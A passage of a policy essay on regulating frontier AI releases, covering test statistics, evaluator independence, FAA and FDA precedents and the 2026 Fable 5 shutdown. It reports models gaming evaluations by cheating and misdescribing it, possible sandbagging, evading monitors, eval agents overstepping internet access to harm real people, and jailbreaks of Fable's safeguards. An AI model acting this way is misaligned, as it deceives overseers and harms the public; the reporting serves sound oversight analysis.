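The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. A model with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such test runs. Solving for p gives a simple approximation, known as the rule of three:

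p ≈ 3/n

A run of 300 trials without a failure puts an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, and a run of 30,000 lowers that bound to 0.01%. Even 0.01% may be too high. If users make a million dangerous requests a day, that rate means 100 failures a day.

A few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't carry out an attack. A model that fails all ten attempts at one of AISI's simulated attacks could still have a true success rate of 26%. At that rate, an attacker who ran the model ten times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

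The bound is also too optimistic if the trials resemble one another. Testers might get their 300 trials by writing 10 scenarios and wording each one 30 ways. If the model responds identically to every wording of a scenario, they have effectively run only 10 trials. If the correlation within each scenario is 0.5, a standard correction is to divide 300 by 1 + 29 × 0.5, which leaves about 19 effective trials and a bound of about 15% instead of 1%. Testers should publish the number of separate scenarios as well as the number of trials.

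A safeguard that fails once in a million ordinary requests may fail every time for an attacker who has found the right wording. Random trials are useful for estimating accidents and everyday misuse, but attackers don't pick their requests at random, so the regulator also needs people who look for the worst case.

If a model behaves differently when it is being tested, running more trials doesn't help, because even 30,000 clean results are weak evidence of how it will behave after release.

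### How far the results can be trusted

A model can cheat on a test and appear more capable than it is, or deliberately underperform and appear less capable.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which models had to break into simulated systems under set rules. All five models tried to get around the rules in some runs, unprompted. They did so in 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview, the lowest rate, and 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, the highest, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These are minimum figures because AISI's automated monitor may have missed some cases. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, so AISI suspects that training methods explain much of the difference.

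When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, their answers didn't reliably disclose cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI's staff therefore read the transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, which takes time. The institute warns that pressure to keep up with fast releases may make this checking difficult, which regulators should consider when developers ask for short deadlines.

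There is less evidence that models deliberately underperform on tests. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) noted in January that models could do this when AISI told them to, but that AISI had no evidence of them doing it spontaneously. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems that evaluated those same models. This makes the tests less independent, and a misaligned model could use that access to sabotage its own evaluation.

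The latest evidence concerns monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on interviews with 25 experts to describe how oversight might get harder. On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were already weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), added that some were weakening "faster than we anticipated".

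The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) summarises the main findings. Recent models can solve much harder problems without writing down their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what they do write when told to. In weakly protected simulations, they were more likely than earlier models to get past a monitor that saw only their actions. Models also sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether they were monitored, and the rule of three fails when that happens.

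Testing is still useful despite these findings. Models struggled to control very long stretches of reasoning, and the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions. AISI had also told the models to behave in these ways and gave no figures for how often they do so in ordinary use. But a regulator shouldn't approve a model based on clean transcripts alone. It should also consider evidence from the model's internal activity and from its use inside the company. It can check its own methods by training a model to underperform and seeing whether testers can identify it without being told which one it is.

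IAPS would go further and have governments verify that developers meet a minimum standard of monitorability. This is sensible, because if a developer trained a model to reason in a form nobody could read, every later test would be less informative.

Testing can also cause harm. In August, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, and it paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened internet controls, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them, and could resume most of the work. If release depended on those tests, a pause like this would either delay every developer or let untested models through. A regulator therefore needs a second laboratory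 that can take over the testing.

### Who should run the tests

A government agency doesn't depend on developers' fees and can use classified knowledge about weapons. But it may lack staff, and other parts of government can interfere with its access to models. In September, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

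Private evaluators could add capacity, and California plans to certify them. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, sets up a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations". These organizations must show expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The state has until 1 January 2028 to certify them. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported.

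An independent evaluator needs its own money for computing and a choice of models from different developers, which a licence alone wouldn't provide. According to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR's six-day investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of computing credits, provided free by OpenAI, the company under investigation. METR also had to use an OpenAI model to read the transcripts. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

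A developer that chooses its own evaluator has a reason to look for a lenient one, a practice Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. Agencies could then assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. The evaluators could be paid from public money or a common industry fund. Anthropic would also require evaluators to certify that they are independent of AI developers, and would consider licensing them.

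Random assignment is the strongest of these remedies, but it needs more evaluators than now exist. If only two organisations can test for biological risks and one already works closely with the developer, only one is left to assign. Ratings can mislead, because an evaluator can write a rigorous-looking report and still miss the danger. The agency should repeat some of each evaluator's tests and lower the rating of any that missed something important. Pooled funding can start immediately and doesn't depend on the number of evaluators. Anthropic would require developers to regularly engage at least one qualified evaluator, but it says only that agencies could use ratings and random assignment.

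The Carnegie Endowment's report on California's frontier AI law, by Singer and colleagues, proposes that public bodies verify companies' claims about risk and whether their precautions work. The report says California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" to do this. An agency wouldn't need to run every test itself, but someone outside the company would need to be able to run them.

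As a further check, the EU AI Act's scientific panel of 60 individual experts, set up on 1 June, can alert the European Commission to a specific risk from a model. TNW reports that such an alert activates the Commission's powers to investigate.

The developer could also run the tests itself under supervision. It already has the model, the computers and most of the experts, so this approach is the fastest but also the easiest to abuse. American aviation has used a version of this approach for decades.

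### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

The FAA must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can use it. The agency reviews the engineering data and carries out inspections and tests to check that the design meets its safety standards (Elias 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, a report for Congress). If a design has a new feature that the standards don't cover, the FAA can write special conditions for it. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate to confirm that it matches the approved design.

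The FAA delegates most of this work. Since 2005, it has authorised whole companies to do certification tasks through special units of their own employees. Legally, these employees represent the FAA and act independently of the company that pays them. A government audit once put the delegated share at more than 90% of certification work, according to AVweb's *FAA Doesnt Do Most Aircraft Certification Work*.

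Delegation avoids a lot of duplicated effort. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, compares roughly 400 FAA certification engineers with at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. The FAA argues that delegating routine checks lets its own staff concentrate on new technology and the most safety-critical systems, but this only works if they know which systems those are.

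### How delegation failed with the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967, so the FAA amended the existing certificate instead of requiring a completely new review. The MAX had larger engines, placed farther forward, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down automatically in rare conditions. The software used only one of the plane's two sensors measuring the angle between the nose and the airflow.

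Boeing changed the design of MCAS in March 2016, shortly after the first test flight. That September, the FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer, including MCAS, to Boeing. The plane entered service in 2017. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air plane until it crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

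Between the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the FAA estimated that the unchanged design would cause about 15 accidents over the life of the fleet. It judged that new instructions for pilots would control the risk until July 2019, while Boeing fixed the flight-control software, MCAS. The FAA didn't get the full details of how MCAS worked until January 2019, nearly two years after it approved the plane.

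The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established process. But the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, and Boeing's certification staff were not independent enough. In a 2016 survey of those staff, almost 40% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

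AI developers often release new versions of existing models every few weeks. Each update can look minor, but a series of them can produce a very different model. An international panel that reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX urged the FAA to look at the cumulative effect of design changes. An AI regulator could do the same by comparing each update with the last version that went through the full tests, not with the previous update.

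### What Congress changed in 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it:

- The FAA approves or rejects each person whom a manufacturer nominates to its certification unit.
- Supervisors at makers of large airliners may not harass or threaten these employees, or give them other work that interferes with their certification duties.
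- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about a design, including how its automated systems can fail, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.
- The FAA must check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain safety assessments.
- FAA employees may not receive bonuses for meeting certification deadlines.

Congress also repealed performance targets from 2018 that had pushed the FAA to certify aircraft faster. According to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, the agency has since delegated less certification work, assigned its own advisers to the largest manufacturers, and used boards of independent specialists to look for dangers that a project's team may have missed.

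Most of these rules would transfer well to AI. The law could require a developer's test staff to report to the regulator as well as to their employer, and forbid managers from pressing them to soften a result. The duty to disclose would need to cover failed and abandoned tests, because a developer could otherwise run an evaluation many times and submit only the best result. The ban on bonuses for speed would also be valuable at an agency with several companies waiting to launch.

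### What the agency must be able to check itself

An AI agency could delegate the long, repetitive test runs to the developer, so that it wouldn't have to buy a computing centre for each launch. It would still need people who can design a test, understand why a model passed it and recognise when a new capability makes the old tests irrelevant. It should keep some tests secret so that developers can't train their models on them, and it should itself run the biological and cyber tests that depend on classified information.

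The agency should also repeat a random sample of the developer's tests. Suppose a developer submits 50 results and 5 are wrong. If the agency repeats 10 of the 50, it has a 69% chance of including at least one of the wrong ones. If it repeats 20, the chance is 93%. Catching the error also depends on the agency recognising a wrong result, which is why it can't hire only auditors.

Boeing's later history suggests how an agency could decide when to trust a company with more of the work. After the crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the airworthiness certificates for finished 737 MAX planes. The FAA tried to restore this authority in 2023, but the inspector general found that it had no objective criteria for doing so, according to View from the Wing. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, and the FAA held off on restoring the authority.

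From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks and compared their findings. The FAA (2026) returned full responsibility for these certificates to Boeing in July, after eight months of comparable results. An AI agency could introduce a new kind of test in the same way. The agency and the developer would both run the test on several models, and the agency would delegate the routine part only once their results agreed. It would take the work back if the results later diverged.

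## Deciding whether a model may be released

Before anyone decides whether a tested model can be released, the law should settle how much danger is acceptable, who has to prove what, how long the decision may take and how a developer can challenge it. In the summer of 2026 the US government restricted two companies' frontier models without having settled any of this.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

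On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers helped the company attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch.

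Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found prompts that got past those safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that officials who had learned of this asked the company on 12 June to take Fable down within 90 minutes (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). At 5:21 that afternoon, the Commerce Department sent a letter barring all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

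Commerce did not describe the danger in its letter, and the government's case emerged through the press. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. An unnamed official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP. People close to Anthropic denied that it had refused anything and said the first call contained no details.

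Anthropic objected that the prompts had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all of them reproduced the one exploit. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new one. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

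Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but others could check its claim, and the government published no evidence against it. If officials knew something they could not reveal, they needed a judge or a panel with security clearances to review it.

On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5, the less protected model, for selected American institutions but kept Fable 5 blocked, Fortune (2026) reported. This was presumably because the government knew who the Mythos customers were. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

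According to DW, Anthropic agreed, as a condition of the model's return, to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed, so Anthropic did not know what would lead to another withdrawal.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after showing it to officials for about a month. At the government's request, it started with around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need approval for each customer. It said this process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks.

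CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, then ran more tests, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made many changes during the talks. But the White House denied having approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when to release their models.

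The two companies may not have received equal treatment. On 22 June, while Anthropic's models were still off, OpenAI updated a cybersecurity model that rivalled Mythos, and the update met little political resistance, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). Both OpenAI's model and Mythos 5 had been restricted in much the same way, with OpenAI offering its model only to selected organisations, so limited access does not readily explain the difference.

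### Licensing without a licence

Rozenshtein, writing in the legal publication Lawfare three days after the order, found the legal basis plausible but the facts unclear. The government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Export controls fit model weights fairly well, because a company can send weights abroad. But Anthropic's customers only send questions to its servers, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that runs on American machines. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend them to such use.

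The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, made the legal case look weaker. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Commerce could argue that foreign users might copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay counters that the same rules let companies share finished software with foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer could reconstruct the source code from it.

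In October, Lawfare published Conner's analysis of what it called a de facto licensing system. In a fuller article for the Center for American Progress, Conner argues that no single step amounted to licensing, but that once the government had shut down Anthropic's models, other developers could hardly treat its requests as optional. OpenAI complied with one two weeks later. Conner also warns that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" and refuse the other. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional veto. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026), which seldom agrees with the Center for American Progress, also calls the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise".

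This description is mostly right. The White House can fairly say that the June executive order rules out compulsory licensing and that OpenAI agreed to its limits. But Anthropic did not agree to the export controls, and the industry knew it. An ordinary licensing system would also have been better for the companies, because applicants know the criteria, get reasons for a refusal and can appeal. The government has not become more open since. In the autumn it withheld key documents about its testing framework from the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite settling a lawsuit over them in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

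### Who has to prove what

When there is any doubt about whether a model is safe, it stays off the market if the developer must prove that it is safe, but can be released if the regulator must prove that it is dangerous. American drug companies have the burden of proof, and AI developers would too under Demis Hassabis's plan once passing the tests became compulsory. In June, Anthropic in practice had to prove that its model was safe, but nobody had told it what would count as proof.

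Developers should carry most of the burden of proof, since they hold most of the evidence and earn the profits. But no number of tests can prove that a model will never cause harm, so a workable rule would assign the burden according to the results of the screening tests. If a model shows no dangerous capability, the developer could release it unless the regulator proves a specific danger. If it does show one, the developer would have to prove that its safeguards meet a published standard before releasing it.

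That standard can't require safeguards that nobody can get around, because every current model would fail. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They tried to plan a bombing with two of the models and an attack on the electrical grid with the other two. Each platform's safeguards activated, but the investigators still obtained usable information from all four in less than 12 hours each, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. GAO acknowledged that it ran too few trials to compare the platforms.

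Nuclear regulators can set a numerical standard. The US goal is less than one chance in 10,000 per year that a reactor's core is damaged, and engineers can estimate the risk from decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has such records for frontier models, so a similar number for AI would mostly be guesswork.

Another possible standard is marginal risk, the harm a release would make possible beyond what people can already do. Anthropic relied on this idea when it showed that older models could reproduce Fable's exploit. The argument is good in a single case, but as a general rule it would mean that once one developer had released a dangerous model by mistake, all the others could release equally dangerous ones. To prevent this, the regulator would need the power to reopen the first approval.

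The best standard is probably a separate requirement for each danger. For example, if a model clearly helps beginners with laboratory work, its safeguards might have to withstand a skilled team for a stated number of hours, and the developer might have to block a successful attacker within a stated time. Setting the exact numbers would involve judgement, but developers would know them in advance. Security doesn't require keeping them secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that export rules for encryption stated which key lengths they covered, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

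The regulator also needs a standard for weaknesses that appear after release. Anthropic is drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort it needs and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. A regulator could use such a scale to decide when to act, but it should set the scores that trigger action itself, because the scale would apply to some of the companies drafting it.

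### Anthropic's options for blocking a model

Anthropic's policy framework from June describes how an agency might block unsafe models. The agency would review developers' published reports and the work of independent evaluators, and could act if it found one of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently qualified or disinterested.
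3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do a proper job.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with their safeguards working.

Only the last of these is about whether a model is dangerous, and Anthropic doesn't say how large a risk must be to count as "significant". It presents the remedies and the limits on the agency's power as options for legislators.

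| Option | What it achieves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for releasing a model with inadequate protection | Makes carelessness expensive | The model stays available, and a rich developer may decide to pay |
| A ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation | Puts strong commercial pressure on the developer | The model that caused the problem may stay on sale |
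| Limits on a model already in use, in extreme cases | Can stop harm that has begun | Disrupts customers and can't recall open weights |
| Remedies only through a lawsuit | Stops officials from punishing a company they dislike | Time, and the decision goes to a judge who may know little about AI |
| Action only on the four violations | Prevents orders based on officials' hunches | The agency can't act on a danger that only its own experts have found |
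| Equal treatment of equally capable models, with fast judicial review | Makes favouritism easier to challenge | Some secrecy and flexibility, because officials have to justify differences |

Anthropic would relax the lawsuit requirement for imminent catastrophic risks. The agency could act provisionally, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. This is a sensible compromise that would have improved matters in June. Commerce could still have acted within hours, but it would soon have had to show a judge stronger evidence than the verbal account Anthropic says it received.

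Limiting the agency to the four violations is too restrictive. If an honest, well-qualified evaluator with full access missed a danger, and government scientists then found it using classified information, none of the violations would apply. A fifth ground, for dangers that the agency's own tests demonstrate and a court confirms, would cover such cases without giving officials unlimited discretion.

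The proposal is also weak on timing. Read literally, its remedies apply only after a developer has released the offending model, because the fines are for models already on the market and the ban covers only further ones. That may be acceptable for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but for open weights the regulator needs the power to block the release beforehand.

### What drug approval teaches about deadlines

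The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now has to approve a new drug before a company may sell it. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug if the agency had not objected within 60 days. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was too weak. She kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962.

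OpenAI's plan to let a developer go ahead when CAISI misses its deadline resembles the 1938 law. The plan would protect companies from a slow agency, but it could also let a dangerous model reach the public because a testing laboratory was short of staff. Officials less stubborn than Kelsey might not find a way to delay the deadline.

The FDA now works to target dates, which are among the goals it accepts in return for industry fees. It aims to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months, and within six for drugs that could be a significant improvement on existing treatments. For most new drugs, this period starts after a 60-day check that the application is complete. If the FDA misses the date, the drug remains unapproved.

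There is some evidence that these deadlines lead to mistakes. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times more likely than others to leave the market for safety reasons. FDA officials disputed the data, and the number of withdrawn drugs was small. The painkiller Vioxx shows how large a mistake can be, though a few more months of review might not have revealed the danger. The FDA approved it in 1999 after a six-month priority review. Its maker withdrew it in 2004, when a long trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA scientist and his colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

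Delay also does harm, and it may do more than approving unsafe products does. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster FDA reviews funded by fees had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 had been lost to drugs that companies later withdrew. Officials have little reason to worry about losses from delay. A patient injured by an approved drug can blame the FDA, but patients who die waiting for a drug usually don't know that it would have helped. An AI regulator would have the same bias, because an attack that used an approved model would get far more attention than a hospital that was hacked when a delayed model could have protected it.

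Both findings are reasons to spend more on reviewers before shortening the deadline. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that under the June order, the public may wait longer than the government's 30 days, because trusted partners get the model before the public does. An AI regulator could have 30 days to decide after receiving a complete application. It could extend that once, by another 30 days, if a named official gave written reasons. If it still had not decided, the developer could sell a model that had shown no dangerous capability. A model that had shown one would remain in limited use, and its developer could ask a court to order a decision within days.

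### Conditions short of refusal

Most decisions should fall between full release and refusal. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the United States has no proportionate remedies for security problems in frontier models. But the government improvised several that summer. It limited GPT-5.6 to a small group at first, let known institutions use Mythos 5, and accepted Fable 5 with a stronger filter.

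Staged access is the most useful of these conditions because the regulator can learn from real use while few people can misuse the model. Access could go first to 20 companies, then to several hundred, then to paying customers with verified identities, and finally to everyone. Each stage should have a date and a test for moving on. The regulator should also publish the rules for choosing the first customers, because early access to a much better model is valuable and officials could use it to reward their friends.

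A stricter filter blocks more requests, including legitimate ones, which makes the product worse. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable's original classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. Users were complaining even before the new classifier blocked more of these requests. A regulator that counted only successful attacks would keep asking for stricter filters, so it should also measure how much legitimate work they prevent.

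Even a notoriously dangerous product can be usable if it is sold only to known customers. Thalidomide has been on sale in the United States since 1998, because it helps against a complication of leprosy and, as researchers later found, a blood cancer. Doctors and pharmacies must register before they handle it, and patients who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests. A developer could similarly offer a biology model only to laboratories it had checked. This restriction doesn't work once a model's weights are published, but a developer could sell supervised access for several months before publishing them.

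Conditional approval can become permanent by default. Under its accelerated route, the FDA approves some drugs for serious conditions on early signs of benefit and requires the company to confirm the benefit later. It approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, this way in 2011. A large trial failed to confirm the benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. A provisional AI approval should therefore end on a fixed date unless the developer has supplied the missing evidence. Otherwise the regulator would have to withdraw a product that millions of people use, and it would probably put that off.

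### Appealing a refusal

Companies have little chance to challenge export controls, because the statute exempts most decisions under it from ordinary judicial review. Legion Legaltech sued over the Fable order on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later. A court ruling also does little for a developer if it takes months and the model is out of date by then.

A regulator that refuses a release should first give the developer a written list of what is wrong. The FDA sends drug companies such a list, and they can respond with new data instead of starting again. An AI developer could first ask for a second opinion, due in perhaps ten days, from technical staff who had not worked on the case. If they upheld the refusal, the developer could appeal to a court whose judges are cleared to see classified evidence. The model should stay in limited use during the appeal, because a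 developer that could release it while waiting would gain most of what it wanted just by appealing.

American courts may require a fast appeal in any case. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for weights should have free speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship, those protections require a censor to decide quickly, go to court to defend a ban and prove that the ban is justified. If judges applied this to model weights, the burden of proof would have to move from the developer to the regulator. Congress could prepare for this by making the regulator defend in court each refusal to allow an open-weight release, while leaving the burden on developers that sell access to a model.

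### When a review is worth the delay

A simple calculation shows how likely a disaster must be before a review pays for itself:

break-even chance = (weeks of delay × cost per week) ÷ (share of the risk removed × size of the harm)

Suppose, for illustration, that a review takes four weeks, each week of delay costs $50 million, and the review halves the chance of a $20 billion harm. The delay costs $200 million. Halving the chance of harm is worth $10 billion multiplied by the original chance, so the review is worth its cost if that chance was above 2%.

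| Change to the example | Break-even chance |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Limited access during the review halves the cost of delay | 1% |
| The review takes eight weeks and finds nothing more | 4% |
| Each week of delay costs $250 million | 10% |
| The review removes only a tenth of the risk | 10% |
| The harm would be $2 billion | 20% |
| The harm would be $200 billion | 0.2% |

The higher cost of delay, $250 million, is plausible. It is a fifth of Anthropic's weekly revenue, which was running at about $1.25 billion in August. But the size of the harm matters most because it is so uncertain. Two people who agree about everything else can reach opposite conclusions if one is thinking of a power cut and the other of a pandemic.

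The same method helps decide when to stop a review. If the chance of the harm is 2%, the expected loss is $400 million. Another week of review costs $50 million, so it is worth it only if it removes at least a further eighth of the original risk. Reviewers probably find the most obvious problems first, so long reviews are harder to justify than short ones.

The government's argument for switching off Fable 5 was weakest on how much of the risk this removed. If older models could do everything that Amazon's technique made possible, switching Fable 5 off removed almost none of the risk, so hardly any estimate of the harm would justify it.

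The calculation leaves out a lot. Nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe from a new model to within a factor of ten, and deaths are hard to price. Some of the developer's lost sales go to its competitors, so society loses less than the company does, but the developer's accounts don't include what customers lose by waiting. A review can also reduce risk before it starts, because a developer that expects one has a reason to fix problems early. The calculation also doesn't show who bears the losses. The developer bears much of the loss from delay, while strangers would suffer most of the harm from a dangerous model, so a developer left to itself will tend to choose too short a review.

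### How much regulation has delayed models so far

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the European Union later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for the United Kingdom was 7%. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% for the EU and 15% for the UK.

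The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason in each of 68 cases, and tentatively chose regulation in 56 of them. In nine others the main reason was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The regulatory obstacle was usually data protection law, especially its rules on training models with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, although its rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

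The delays seldom kept Europeans from the best models. British users never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time. EU users waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while that model ranked highest, but European developers could build products on it from the first day.

None of these laws made companies wait for approval, so the study can't show how long a release review would delay models. But it suggests that unclear rules cause delays even when no review is required. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, but the EU had more delays. GovAI attributes this to more aggressive enforcement and to EU regulators taking longer to explain how the rules applied to language models. Delays became rarer over time, possibly because the rules became clearer, though the companies also had more reason to sell everywhere.

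GovAI found no public release in the first five months of 2026 that came late to either market. In June, an American order cut off all European access to Fable 5. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that President Macron of France, at a lunch that month with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that it would damage the American companies too if Washington could switch models off overnight.

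## Choosing what to limit when setting the pace

While a developer waits for a decision on releasing a model, it can keep training its next model and use the unreleased one to help. A regulator that wants to set the pace therefore has to choose whether to slow public releases, the growth of capability inside companies, or the use of AI to build its successors.

People who call for pacing usually mean slowing AI development inside companies. The AI Futures Project, known for its forecasts of AI progress, defines pacing in *How to pace the US frontier* as controlling when developers in a country reach a specified level of capability. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that, under this definition, a company that keeps building but holds its new models back from the public isn't pacing. The economics newsletter Noahpinion calls the use of AI to design better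 AI the biggest question in the debate.

### Why spacing out releases is not enough

The simplest rule would set a minimum interval between releases. Suppose a developer trains a clearly better model every two months, and the law lets it release one every six. Customers would get every third model, but the company's researchers would have all of them on the same dates as before. Research might speed up, because chips that would have run the new models for customers would be free for other work. Each release would also be a bigger jump in capability, which Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulators to avoid.

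A company's unreleased models can be well ahead of its public ones, as Anthropic's own figures show. On 4 December, Anthropic published data on three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model the company had released.

Release intervals are at least easy to check, since launch dates are public. The regulator would need to define what counts as a new model, and Anthropic's test of whether an update is materially more capable would be enough. An interval also gives software makers time to fix the flaws that a new model finds. Amodei wrote in a post cited by Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of its lead by doing so. Delaying a release protects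 the public from that model but doesn't stop the company from building a more dangerous one.

### The open letter and Amodei's two essays

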